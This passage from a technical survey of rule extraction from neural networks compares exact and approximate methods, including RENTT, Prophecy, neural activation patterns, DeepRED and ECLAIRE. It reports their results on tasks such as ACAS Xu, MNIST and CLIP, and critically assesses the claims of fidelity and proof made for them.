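Each C5 condition concerns one feature, so C5 has to approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase of small rules. An EC-DT condition can weigh all the features at once and follow the slant exactly. That pays off for the circle and the sheepdog. For room occupancy it buys a twentieth of a percentage point of fidelity, at the price of five times as many rules with nine times as many conditions each. (Nguyen and colleagues pruned the trees before counting, so the table does not show how many patterns were feasible.)

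EC-DT removes contradictory rules only after it has generated the tree. The algorithm of Chang and colleagues checks each branch while building the tree. At every node, it looks for a neuron that can still be either on or off, using linear programs to test whether sets of linear inequalities have a solution. If there is such a neuron, the tree splits on it. If there is none but more than one class can still have the highest score, the tree splits on the difference between two class scores. Otherwise the node becomes a leaf.

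They wanted the trees for verification, not for people to read. One of their examples has a single hidden neuron with output z = max(x, 0) and three possible actions. For a solver, the network becomes this CNF:

(z ≥ x) AND (z ≥ 0) AND (z = 0 OR z = x) AND (action 3 OR z ≤ 0.001) AND (action 1 OR z > 0.001)

The tree needs no variable for the hidden neuron:

(action 3 OR x ≤ 0.001) AND (action 1 OR x > 0.001)

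The first formula grows in proportion to the number of neurons, because each neuron adds one variable and a few requirements. The second contains only inputs and actions, but it can grow with the number of regions. Using the second formula was worthwhile for small controllers. The algorithm converted every controller in under 60 seconds, and checking the tree instead of the network was up to 21 times faster in a task where a car must climb a hill. In a pole-balancing task, which has four inputs instead of two, the speedup was at most twofold.

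### Symbolic execution of the whole network

The previous section used symbolic execution to get one path condition per input. Symbolic execution can also follow every route through the network. Schlüter and Nolte show why the result is much larger than the program. Writing a layer of n ReLU neurons as a single choice between cases takes 2ⁿ branches. Handling the neurons one after another takes only n if-statements, but there can still be 2ⁿ routes through them. Program analysts call this growth *path explosion*. The number of routes is still finite, because a ReLU network has no loops.

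Schlüter and Nolte store the routes in *typed affine decision structures* (TADS). Like EC-DT trees, these have linear tests at the inner nodes and linear functions at the leaves, but they support different operations. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) shows that TADS can be added and subtracted like the functions they represent. Subtracting one network's structure from another's gives the exact regions where their outputs differ, which would be awkward to find by comparing two long lists of rules. Schlüter and Nolte also introduce partial TADS, which cover only part of the execution, to limit path explosion.

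### Keeping only the paths that data use

A more drastic way to save space is to leave out every path that no example in a data set follows. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) do this in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* with an algorithm called Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation (RENTT). It runs the data through the network layer by layer, records which patterns occur, and creates nodes only for those.

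| Data set | Hidden neurons | Conceivable patterns | Nodes in the RENTT tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine Quality | 8 + 4 | 4,096 | 68 |
| Iris | 8 + 4 | 4,096 | 114 |
| California Housing | 8 + 4 | 4,096 | 159 |
| Car Evaluation | 8 + 4 | 4,096 | 398 |
| Forest Cover Type | 64 + 32 | about 8 × 10²⁸ | 7,638,684 |

The Forest Cover Type data has 581,012 examples, so the tree has about 13 nodes per example, even though it is a tiny fraction of the full tree.

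Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with EC-DT on three small classification data sets, using a workstation with 96 GB of memory. They fitted curves to the measurements, with x as the number of hidden neurons, and extended the curves to networks far larger than those they ran:

| | RENTT | EC-DT |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of runtime | x^1.3 to x^1.5 | x^18.9 to x^19.0 |
| Growth of memory | x^1.7 to x^1.9 | x^8.6 to x^8.7 |
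| Estimated runtime at 10,000 neurons | 3 to 30 minutes | 4 to 6 × 10⁴⁹ years |
| Estimated memory at 10,000 neurons | 31 to 630 GB | 2 to 4 × 10²³ GB |

The EC-DT estimates would greatly understate the size of a full tree at 10,000 neurons, because they come from a power of x fitted to small networks, and such a tree grows exponentially. EC-DT also does a different job from RENTT, whose tree can never have more paths than the data has examples. The largest of the three data sets has 1,728 examples, and adding neurons makes the paths longer without raising that limit.

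However, RENTT's tree is exact only on patterns that occurred in the training and test data. The corresponding DNF therefore lacks some conjunctions. The remaining ones are correct, but a new input may satisfy none of them. This can happen often, as it did with the Spambase test emails that fell into regions without training emails. Monke and colleagues note that the missing path can be added when such an input arrives, but this requires the original network.

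The method is not yet practical for images. The mathematics covers convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image, but the software handles only fully connected networks, and none of the experiments used images. The bigger problem is size, because each filter counts as a separate neuron at every position. A layer of 32 filters of 3 × 3 pixels on a 28 × 28 image has 32 × 26 × 26 = 21,632 neurons by Monke and colleagues' formula, more than twice the number in their extrapolation. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, adds six comparisons for every 2 × 2 patch.

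*Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (Seidel and Borghoff, 2025) also builds paths from given inputs and merges them into a tree. Working back from the output to the inputs, its method keeps a neuron if its activation times its weight into a neuron already on the path is "sufficiently large". It then records the input values that mattered, whereas an exact trace records inequalities. The resulting paths can be shorter and easier to read than exact traces.

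Seidel and Borghoff call the models equivalent in their title, but their procedure doesn't guarantee equivalence. They specify no cut-off for "sufficiently large" and report no fidelity. In the small network, the second input contributes zero to every neuron at (1, 0), so any positive cut-off drops it, leaving only x₁ = 1 on the path to class 1. That path also covers (1, 0.8), which the network assigns to class 2. An exact trace avoids this mistake because its inequalities limit x₂ even when x₂ is zero.

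### From an exact tree to feature importance

Monke and colleagues build an exact tree, but its tests combine many features at once, and they judge such trees too complex to understand directly. They therefore explain the network by summarising the tree with *feature importance*, which they argue is quick to compute, familiar, and correct for the network.

For one input, RENTT reports the same numbers as Re3: each feature's weight in the local linear function (its *effect*) and its *contribution* to the score. For the whole network, RENTT averages over the regions that contain data, counting each region equally regardless of how many examples it contains.

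Suppose the data reach all six regions of the small network. The effects on the class 1 score are then:

| Region | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Tie, A and B off | 0 | 0 |
| Class 1, B off | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Class 2, A off | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Class 1, A and B on | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Tie, A and B on | 0 | 0 |
| Class 2, A and B on | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| **Average** | **0.18** | **−0.32** |

Judging by the average, raising x₁ helps class 1, but it hurts class 1 in the region with A off and B on. In the two tie regions, a small change in either feature has no effect. Each weight in the average was exact under certain conditions, but the averages omit those conditions and the boundaries, so nobody could recover u > 0 AND u > 0.4v from them.

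Monke and colleagues treat RENTT's importance values as ground truth for judging other methods, including SHAP and LIME. On classification tasks, the relative differences between RENTT's values for single predictions and those of the other methods ranged from about 1,700% to over 10,000%. Some of the disagreement arises because SHAP measures contributions relative to an average prediction, while RENTT measures them relative to the constant in the local linear function. When the researchers corrected for this in a network trained to compute |x|, SHAP's values matched RENTT's. They acknowledge that "importance" has several meanings and that such a comparison can favour one's own definition. The large differences alone therefore do not show that the other methods are wrong.

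The |x| example also shows that averaging can hide an input's effect. The effect of x is −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right. With one region on each side, the average effect is zero, although x alone determines the output.

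## Short rules over the neurons of one hidden layer

A formula can be shorter if its conditions apply only to neurons in one late hidden layer. Inputs with thousands of different traces may share the same few neuron states in that layer, so one short rule can cover them all. Gopinath and colleagues introduced a method for finding such *layer rules* in 2019, and *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes the tool that grew out of it. The name Prophecy now refers to both the method and the tool.

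### How Prophecy finds a rule

Prophecy needs a trained network, a set of inputs and a choice of layer. The original version has five steps:

1. Run the network on every input and record which neurons in the chosen layer are on.
2. Label each input by the network's own output, for example "class 1" or "not class 1".
3. Train a decision tree to predict these labels from the recorded neuron states.
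4. Keep the paths that end in pure leaves, where every input has the same label. Each of these paths is a candidate rule.
5. Rank the candidates by support, then test them on other data or ask a solver to prove them.

Prophecy takes less computation than greedily shortening a single trace, because it calls the solver only after it has a finished candidate, not at every step.

Gopinath and colleagues illustrate the first layer of their two-input network with five inputs. The table below adds the states of the second layer:

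| Input | A | B | C | D | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | on | off | yes |
| (1, −1) | on | off | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | on | off | yes |
| (0, 1) | off | on | off | on | no |
| (4, 3) | on | on | off | on | no |

In the first layer, the only pure path for class 1 is "A on AND B off". The inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3) have the same first-layer states but different classes, so they share a mixed leaf, which Prophecy discards. The remaining rule therefore does not cover (1, 0).

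In the second layer, a single test separates the labels, and the tree could use either "C on" or "D off". "C on" is a correct rule because D is off whenever C is on, which makes the class 1 score C − D positive. "D off" fails at (−1, 0), where all four neurons are off and the scores tie at zero. None of the five inputs shows this failure, but a solver would find one that does.

When that happens, Prophecy strengthens the rule by adding every neuron state that all the supporting inputs share in the layer. Here it adds "C on", which makes the rule correct. If the stronger rule also fails, Prophecy tries the complete layer pattern of one supporting input. If that fails too, it drops the rule.

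### One layer rule as a DNF of paths

"C on" leaves A and B free, so it is equivalent to an OR over their four possible combinations. C cannot be on when A is off, which eliminates two of them:

(A on AND B off AND C on) OR (A on AND B on AND C on)

These are the two traces of class 1, without the redundant condition "D off". The single condition "C on" therefore covers the whole class, which is about 44% of a disc centred on zero, while "A on AND B off" covers only 25%.

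Gopinath and colleagues prove the general version. A layer rule is equivalent to a DNF that extends the rule with every possible pattern of the neurons feeding it and joins the results with OR. Each extended pattern is closed and has a convex region, so a layer rule describes a union of convex regions. The layer rule is short because this DNF, which can have a huge number of conjunctions, is not written out. In a network with 50 neurons per layer, 200 neurons feed the fifth layer, which allows 2²⁰⁰ conceivable conjunctions, although many of them match no input.

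The choice of layer therefore matters. Rules in early layers tend to have small support. Gopinath and colleagues warn that a rule close to the output may just gather every path to the class, which is uninteresting. For example, the rule "C on" is correct and complete, but it means little more than that class 1 has the higher score.

### The aircraft study

In their main case study from 2019, Gopinath and colleagues examined one of the 45 networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones under development at the US Federal Aviation Administration. The network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. It uses the distance, direction and speed of a nearby aircraft to choose among five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

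They learned rules from 384,221 inputs, which took about 45 seconds per layer. The 25 "layer patterns" they report are groups of patterns, one for each combination of five layers and five advisories, and together they contain about 45,000 patterns.

The number of inputs each pattern covered, called its support, varied widely. One pattern in the fifth layer covered 109,417 inputs, 28% of the data, all with the advisory "clear of conflict", which is common and involves no turn. For "weak left", which turns the aircraft, the same layer needed 776 patterns to cover 3,742 inputs, an average of fewer than five inputs per pattern.

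The solver Reluplex could not prove the large pattern as the tree had learned it. It proved a strengthened version within five minutes, but that version fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, so it was no longer a short rule. The researchers also wrote out part of the pattern's DNF by adding the earlier-layer states of 5,532 supporting inputs. This gave 3,600 distinct input rules, and Reluplex proved each one in about a minute.

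The pattern was also useful as a stepping stone in other proofs. To show that every input in some region gets "clear of conflict", one can show that the region implies the pattern and that the pattern implies the advisory. Gopinath and colleagues tried this on three safety properties:

| Property | Direct proof | Proof using the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | unfinished after 12 hours | 1 hour, then up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
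| 3 | 5 hours | 6 minutes, then up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

For properties 2 and 3, the pattern covered only 69% and 58% of the known inputs in the region, so the researchers had to check the rest separately. They ran many of these checks in parallel, so the times in the last two rows understate the total computation.

### Turning neuron states into flight conditions

Because an aviation engineer cannot judge a rule about 48 unnamed neurons, Gopinath and colleagues expressed rules in terms of the network's inputs in two ways.

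The first was the box of ranges already shown for the small network. A linear program looks for the widest ranges at which every inequality still holds in the worst case. In the small network's box, the worst case for x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 is both features at their maximum, where the sum is exactly zero. For the aircraft network, two of the resulting rules were:

| Input | Clear of conflict | Strong left |
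|---|---|---|
| Distance | 31,900 to 37,976 | 499 |
| Direction of the other aircraft (radians) | 1.684 to 2.513 | −3.14 to −0.314 |
| Heading of the other aircraft (radians) | −2.83 | −3.14 to 0 |
| Own speed | 414 to 507 | 100 to 571 |
| Speed of the other aircraft | 300 | 0 to 150 |

Domain experts could check such rules against their own knowledge, and they validated several that were new to them. But some of the ranges came from patterns that had high support but that Reluplex had failed to prove within 12 hours, so the experts judged those ranges without a proof.

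The second translation, a *minimal assignment*, starts from one input with every feature fixed at its actual value and frees the features one at a time, as long as a solver confirms that the layer rule still holds. For a second-layer rule with a support of about 51,700 inputs, this left three fixed values: a distance of 48,608, a direction of −3.14 and a heading of −2.83. With these values, the advisory was "clear of conflict" whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. The experts confirmed that this property of the network was valid and novel. The assignment is easy to read, but it requires three exact values, so it covers only a very small part of the possible encounters.

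### Rules for handwritten digits

On the MNIST network with ten layers of ten neurons, layer rules were shorter than input rules and covered more images. For the digit 6, a rule in the seventh layer fixed six neurons and covered 5,145 images, while the input rule fixed eleven neurons and covered 3,904.

Input rules and layer rules also grouped images differently. Gopinath and colleagues fitted ranges to five input rules taken from a single layer rule and showed the results as pictures. Images from one input rule looked alike, while the layer rule grouped different ways of writing the same digit. This suggests that the later layer responds to something closer to the digit than to particular pixels, although a few pictures are weak evidence.

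When Reluplex rejected a candidate pattern, it returned an image that fitted the pattern but that the network put in a different class. These images were often close to ones that the network classified correctly.

The 2025 tool adds conditions on a neuron's value, such as "neuron 4 > 0.7", to the original on/off conditions. It can also look for rules that predict whether the network is right or wrong, instead of which class it chooses. Gopinath and colleagues give three examples from a small image network trained on MNIST:

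| Rule for | Conditions | Training images covered | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified 2s | 15 on/off states | 917 | 94.7% | 18.4% |
| Correctly classified 5s | 12 thresholds | 4,332 | 100% | 78.2% |
| Misclassified images | 7 thresholds | 54 | 80% | 30% |

A rule's *precision* is the share of images satisfying it that have the stated outcome. Its *recall* is the share of images with that outcome that satisfy the rule. Prophecy keeps only pure leaves, so all three rules had 100% precision on the training images, and only the test figures are informative.

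An image that satisfies the first rule is very probably a correctly classified 2. But the rule covers only about 18% of correctly classified 2s. The network must have reached the right answer for the rest through other neuron states, so this rule only partly explains how the network recognises a 2. A fuller account would join the digit's other rules to this one with OR, and each added rule makes the formula longer.

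The rule for 5 has much better recall but explains less than it seems to. Its layer has ten neurons and appears to be the output layer, with one score per digit. The rule requires the score for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and every other score to stay below 1,800, except the score for 9, which may reach 2,664. This is nearly the same as requiring 5 to have the highest score, so the rule has the problem with late layers raised in the 2019 study.

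### A vision-language model

Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a model that rates how well a caption fits an image and can classify images by choosing the best caption. CLIP correctly classified 98.1% of 5,173 pictures of cars and trucks. The researchers recorded 263,168 neuron values from one layer for each of 400 correctly classified pictures and 97 misclassified ones, then looked for rules that separated the two groups.

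The best rule for correct classifications had six conditions and covered 92% of the correctly classified training images with 100% precision. On the test images, its precision fell to 67.0% and its recall to 69%. The rule for errors did worse, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 8%.

The reported percentages imply a test set of 149 images, of which CLIP classified 100 correctly. A rule with no conditions, which predicted that CLIP was correct on every image, would therefore have a precision of 67.1% and a recall of 100%. With 263,168 neurons to choose from and only about 350 training images, a tree can easily find tests that separate the labels by chance. These results don't support Gopinath and colleagues' view that the rules show potential.

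They also ran a version with separate labels for cars and trucks. The rule for correctly classified cars reached a test precision of 59%. This is well above the group's 34% share of the test images, but below the 70% that recognising every car would have given, since CLIP was right about 50 of the 71 cars in the test set. The rule may therefore only distinguish cars from trucks, without capturing anything about when CLIP is right.

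### One pattern for a whole class

Whereas Prophecy divides a class among many rules, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, look for a single *neural activation pattern* that most inputs of a class share, using neurons from all the hidden layers. Instead of building a decision tree, they count how many training images of the class turn each neuron on. With a cut-off δ of 0.99, a neuron must be on if at least 99% of the images turn it on, and off if at most 1% do. All other neurons can be either on or off.

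Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern, which makes it stricter. For the digit 1, with 1,135 test images, the effect was:

| δ | Images of 1 that fit the pattern | Images of other digits that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

The network had four layers of 256 neurons. For δ = 0.99, the solver Marabou proved that the network assigns class 1 to every possible image that fits the pattern, including images unlike any in the data. A proved rule that covers 84% of a class's unseen images is a strong result, but patterns of this kind are long. They fixed more than 700 neurons in the network, compared with 15 in Prophecy's rule for the digit 2.

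The pattern for δ = 1.00 looks better on test images, where it covers 99% of the 1s and only eight of the 1,132 images that fit it show another digit. But Marabou found images that fit the pattern and get class 0, 2, 8 or 9, even when each pixel had to stay within 0.2 of its value in a particular image of a 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any two digits, it could also construct an input that fits both patterns. An input gets only one class, so at most one of the ten patterns for δ = 1.00 can be a correct rule. With δ = 0.99, no input can fit two of the patterns.

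In the 2024 follow-up, Geng and colleagues removed neurons that were unnecessary for the proof. They shortened the MNIST patterns described earlier and two patterns for a breast cancer classifier with four layers of 32 neurons. One of the breast cancer patterns shrank from 102 neurons to 31 while its coverage of test cases rose from 81% to 95%. The other shrank from 93 to 32, and its coverage rose from 80% to 94%. A rule with 31 conditions is short enough to print, but each condition still refers to an unnamed neuron.

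They also returned to the aircraft network's "weak left" advisory, for head-on encounters. A pattern learned from three example inputs covered 10.6% of the region where the network gives this advisory. Learning from the whole region raised the figure to 26.4%, and removing unnecessary neurons raised it to 32.4%, the most that any single pattern covered.

### Proved for all inputs or tested on some

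A tested rule is enough for some purposes. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues used layer rules as shortcuts in a larger MNIST network. If an image satisfied a rule partway through, they returned the rule's class and skipped the remaining layers. They kept rules with at least 98% accuracy on 5,000 validation images. The shortcuts reduced running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%. That is about 70% more errors, which may be acceptable for sorting digits.

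Testing may also be the only option, as it was for the patterns that Geng and colleagues estimated for VGG-19. These patterns covered about 40% of the training images in each class. To test them, the researchers slightly altered correctly classified images until the network misclassified them, making 100 such versions of each image. None of the altered images still fitted the pattern. This is encouraging, but a different attack might produce misclassified images that do.

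Even a proof may not cover every image that satisfies the rule. To verify a rule, the 2025 version of Prophecy finds the training images that satisfy it, then has Marabou check only images whose pixels and neuron values all stay within the ranges found in that group. Within these ranges, Marabou proved the rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. For the digit 2, it ruled out six of the nine other digits but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3.

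When a proof fails, the tool narrows the range of allowed neuron values to those of one image, and finally does the same for the pixels. Once the pixels are fixed, the proof amounts to running the network once, so a report that a rule is "proved" means little unless it gives the ranges used.

Part of the difficulty is unavoidable. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) studied whether a set of rules is true of a network, whether the rules contradict each other, and whether they determine the output for every input. Most versions of these problems are co-NP-complete, so a counterexample is easy to check once found, but no known method can efficiently rule out counterexamples in every case. Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, though Gopinath and colleagues had been proving their own extracted rules since 2019.

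More recent work uses neuron states to make the proofs themselves easier. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, start from one input and look for a formula over the input features that guarantees its class. They use the neuron states observed on that input in two ways. In *guiding*, the solver tries each neuron's observed state first but can still try the other. In *fixing*, it considers only the observed state, and the final formula must include the corresponding inequality. A mixed strategy leaves a neuron unfixed if its state switches when a small change to the input alters the class.

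The tests used networks with up to 14 layers of 50 neurons and a limit of 5 to 15 minutes per explanation. Without guiding or fixing, the solver never finished on networks with more than four layers. The mixed strategy was usually the fastest or second fastest.

In heart-attack networks with one to four layers, every explanation found by guiding alone lay inside the one found by fixing all the neurons. This is surprising, because fixing neurons excludes inputs with other states and so should make an explanation narrower. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that the fixed region was still large, and that its simpler constraints let the solver generalise more easily within it.

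A smaller experiment searched each hidden layer for conditions on the neuron values that together guarantee the class. This comes closer to rules that link the layers, where the conditions on one layer lead to those on the next until the output. With the neurons fixed, the search solved medical problems on which it had otherwise run out of time, but it failed on all the image data sets.

The main method's explanations are correct for every input they cover, but their formulas can take up megabytes. To show what changes a formula allows, the researchers take a few seconds to compute a picture of how far each pixel of a digit can darken without changing the class.

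## Extracting rules layer by layer

The conditions in a layer rule refer to unnamed neurons. An older family of methods explains each condition using the neurons one layer earlier, then explains those neurons in the same way, until only input features remain. Combining the steps into one formula was the hard part.

### Combinations that switch a neuron on

The early methods assumed that inputs are 0 or 1 and that neurons are nearly always fully on or fully off. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) describes one of them, LiMin Fu's KT (1994). KT looks for combinations of signals that confirm or rule out the output, then repeats the search at each earlier layer until it reaches the inputs.

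Take a neuron with inputs a, b, c and d, weights of 4, 4, 4 and 1, and a bias of −7. Any two of a, b and c add up to 8, which is enough to switch it on. One of them together with d gives only 5. The search therefore finds:

(a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c)

A neuron with 20 binary inputs has over a million input combinations. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) note in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction* that some networks lose accuracy when their neurons are forced to be nearly on or nearly off.

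Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N method (1993) looks for connections with similar weights. Inputs with similar weights are almost interchangeable, so only the number that are on matters, and the formula above becomes "at least 2 of a, b, c". Wurm's broader definition of the format also allows "exactly" and "at most". Ordinary rules are then a special case of M-of-N rules, but checking either kind is co-NP-complete, so the shorter M-of-N format is no harder to check by that measure.

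### CRED's two rounds of trees

In 2001, Sato and Tsukimoto replaced the search through weights with decision trees learned from data. Their method, CRED, handles networks with one hidden layer. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016), in *DeepRED*, illustrate it with a small example. A first tree predicts the class from the values of the hidden neurons and yields one rule for class 1:

IF h₂ > 0.5 AND h₁ ≤ 0.6 THEN class 1

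CRED then takes each condition separately. It labels every training example by whether h₂ > 0.5 holds and learns a second tree that predicts this label from the inputs. In the example, the second tree gives three ways to satisfy the condition:

- i₀ > 0.5
- i₀ ≤ 0.5 AND i₁ = a
- i₀ ≤ 0.5 AND i₁ = b

Another tree explains h₁ ≤ 0.6, and substituting both sets of rules into the first rule leaves only input conditions.

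Because the trees choose the thresholds, they can use several for one neuron and leave out neurons that don't help. The method can also handle continuous inputs, which were a problem before. But every step is now an approximation learned from examples.

CRED also merges similar rules, keeping only the features they share and the looser threshold for each. González and colleagues give an example in which "a ≤ 0.3 AND b > 4 AND c > 2" and "a ≤ 0.2 AND b > 3 AND d > 2" become "a ≤ 0.3 AND b > 3". The merged rule covers every case the two original rules covered and many others. They found this merging too aggressive for deep networks, where errors pass from one layer to the next.

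### DeepRED, from output to input

DeepRED extends CRED to any number of hidden layers. For each class, it proceeds as follows:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record every neuron's value. Start from the rule "IF the output for this class is above 0.5 THEN predict it".
2. Learn a tree that predicts this condition from the last hidden layer, and write its paths as rules.
3. For each distinct condition in those rules, label the examples by whether it holds, and learn a tree that predicts the label from the layer before.
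4. Repeat step 3 until the trees test input features.
5. Merge the rules one layer at a time, starting at the output. Replace each condition with the rules that imply it, distribute AND over OR, and delete contradictory rules and redundant conditions.

The small network of Gopinath and colleagues shows all of this at work. On the five inputs used earlier to illustrate Prophecy, the following trees would fit perfectly:

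| Condition | Rules that imply it |
|---|---|
| class 1 | C > 0.15 |
| C > 0.15 | A > 0.5 AND B ≤ 4 |
| A > 0.5 | x₂ ≤ 0.5, or x₂ > 0.5 AND x₂ > 2 |
| B ≤ 4 | x₂ ≤ 2 |

Substituting and distributing gives:

(x₂ ≤ 0.5 AND x₂ ≤ 2) OR (x₂ > 0.5 AND x₂ > 2 AND x₂ ≤ 2)

The second conjunction contradicts itself, and x₂ ≤ 2 is redundant in the first, so the rule simplifies to "IF x₂ ≤ 0.5 THEN class 1". This rule is correct for all five inputs, but it omits x₁, which the exact formula depends on. At (0.2, 0.4), the rule gives class 1 but the network gives class 2. Five examples are far too few, but the same error can occur in a larger dataset wherever the data are sparse.

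### Why the rules multiply

Suppose a rule has three conditions and four rules explain each of them. The rule is then an AND of three ORs, and converting this CNF to DNF gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules.

If the substituted rules have three conditions each, the 64 new rules have up to nine conditions each. Substituting through one more layer can turn each of them into 4⁹ = 262,144 rules, for a total of nearly 17 million. In practice, deleting contradictions after every layer keeps the number far lower, but this isn't guaranteed.

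Shams, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) give the general expression in *REM*: with x rules of y conditions each and z replacements per condition, one merging step forms x · zʸ combinations. Their method, REM-D, follows DeepRED but reduces the computation in two ways. It uses C5, the successor of DeepRED's tree learner C4.5, and it merges each layer's rules immediately, so it doesn't build trees for conditions it has already deleted. The growth is still exponential in the worst case.

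### DeepRED's tests in 2016

Zilke and colleagues tried DeepRED on five networks with two to five hidden layers, varying the tree settings, the amount of data and the input pruning. They stopped any run that needed more than 10 gigabytes of memory or 24 hours.

| Task | Layer sizes | Runs | Finished | Out of memory | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 against the rest | 784-10-5-2 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
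| Letters, reduced to two classes | 16-40-30-26 | 36 | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| Artificial task I | 5-10-5-2 | 36 | 11 | 24 | 1 |
| Artificial task II | 5-10-5-2 | 36 | 23 | 13 | 0 |
| Parity of eight inputs | 8-8-4-4-2-2-2 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 141 runs, 65 (46%) failed, mostly during merging, when the first two layers had produced many rules. On the digits, DeepRED worked only after pruning had removed the pixels that the network did not need.

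DeepRED did best on parity. Given 150 of the 256 possible inputs, it produced rules that also matched the network on the other 106. C4.5, which used only the network's inputs and outputs, never did better than chance. Flipping any one bit changes the parity, so no single bit is informative, and the examples most similar to a new one have the opposite label.

The problem was easier because the network computed parity in stages, combining inputs in pairs and then combining the results. A tree for one pair requires only examples of that pair's four combinations, whatever the other inputs are. For parity of four inputs, Zilke and colleagues point out that the four examples 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 are enough, because they contain every combination of the first pair and every combination of the second.

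The final formula nevertheless had 128 rules with eight conditions each, or 1,024 conditions in total, and no DNF for this function can be shorter. DeepRED produced it by expanding a shorter description that it had already extracted. That description builds the function in stages from seven "one or the other but not both" formulas, each with two conjunctions of two conditions, for a total of 28 conditions.

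In task I, the first of the two artificial tasks, the class can depend on comparisons between continuous features, such as x₃ > x₄ AND x₄ > x₅, which C4.5 handles badly because each of its tests uses only one feature. DeepRED's best rules for this task were much shorter and more faithful than C4.5's. Task II replaces the comparisons with the single test x₅ > 0.8, and C4.5 was clearly better there.

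Zilke and colleagues offer only the explanation that the network's structure seemed to "confuse" DeepRED, but they also report that DeepRED's fidelity was much the same on both tasks, so the main change was that C4.5 improved. A likely explanation is that task II already has a short description in terms of the inputs. The network spreads that description over 15 hidden neurons, and DeepRED has to reassemble it from many approximate trees. Extracting rules layer by layer helps when the hidden neurons compute something simpler than the direct mapping from inputs to output, but otherwise it adds errors and conditions.

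### The parity network was built by hand

Zilke and colleagues had built the parity network themselves, with very few connections. González and colleagues trained ordinary, fully connected networks of the same shape and did not get the same result. Most of the logic was between the inputs and the first hidden layer, where each rule depended on most of the inputs. Accuracy on unseen examples never rose above 50%, and it fell as they added training data.

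They therefore tried retraining networks to make extraction easier. One method prunes the network, removing connections as long as it stays accurate. A second also pushes neurons towards their highest or lowest values. They tested both on 20 Boolean functions, including parity. Without retraining, DeepRED's rules were not significantly better than those of C4.5. After pruning, and with a quarter of the examples available, DeepRED's rules beat C4.5's on 16 of the 20 functions. Accuracy on parity stayed at 50% or below with every method they tried.

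Retraining had its clearest effect on the intermediate rules. One of the functions was:

(x₁ AND x₃ AND x₅) OR (NOT x₀ AND x₂ AND NOT x₃ AND NOT x₄ AND NOT x₅)

DeepRED needed 35 input conditions to explain the first hidden layer's neurons in the original network, but only eight after both kinds of retraining. In the retrained network, one first-layer neuron stood for "x₁ AND x₃", another for "x₂ AND NOT x₃", and a third for x₅. A single neuron in the next layer was low when the first half of the formula held and high when the second half did. Working through the substitutions shows that both sets of rules compute exactly the target function, so they differ only in readability. However, the simpler rules describe the retrained network, and explaining the original one still requires the 35 conditions.

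### Replacing the whole premise at once

In *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik avoid the multiplication with a method called ECLAIRE. For each hidden layer separately, it first learns rules that predict the network's output class directly from that layer's values. Then, for each rule, it labels the training examples by whether they meet all the rule's conditions, and learns one tree that predicts this label from the inputs.

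If four paths of that tree lead to "true", the original rule becomes four rules, where DeepRED would have produced 64. ECLAIRE turns two rules whose premises have N₁ and N₂ replacements into N₁ + N₂ rules, whereas DeepRED turns a single rule whose two conditions have N₁ and N₂ replacements into N₁ × N₂ rules. ECLAIRE runs in polynomial time and can process the layers in parallel.

The gain comes from omitting rules that link one hidden layer to the next, so ECLAIRE cannot show how a decision developed from layer to layer. It derives a separate set of rules over the network's inputs from each layer, and the combined set decides by majority vote.

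The comparison covered six tasks, using five-fold cross-validation on each data set. No run could take longer than six hours on a laptop. The DeepRED in the table is a re-implementation that uses C5, and the last column shows results for C5 trained to imitate the network's outputs. Each cell gives the fidelity and the number of rules, with standard deviations across the folds.

| Task | ECLAIRE | REM-D | DeepRED | C5 on outputs |
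|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 91.4 ± 2.4%; 87 ± 16 | 88.2 ± 3.1%; 3,337 ± 6,281 | 88.1 ± 4.0%; 9,150 ± 16,010 | 53.0 ± 0.2%; 1 ± 0 |
| Tumour receptor status | 94.7 ± 0.2%; 48 ± 15 | 92.3 ± 2.1%; 1,573 ± 2,936 | 92.3 ± 2.4%; 4,141 ± 8,023 | 93.0 ± 1.2%; 22 ± 3 |
| Tumour tissue type | 89.4 ± 1.8%; 30 ± 12 | 89.4 ± 2.7%; 71 ± 50 | 89.3 ± 4.6%; 599 ± 355 | 89.3 ± 1.0%; 13 ± 3 |
| Gamma rays | 87.4 ± 1.2%; 396 ± 75 | 81.1 ± 1.7%; 3,617 ± 6,748 | 81.0 ± 1.7%; 5,143 ± 9,799 | 85.4 ± 2.5%; 58 ± 4 |
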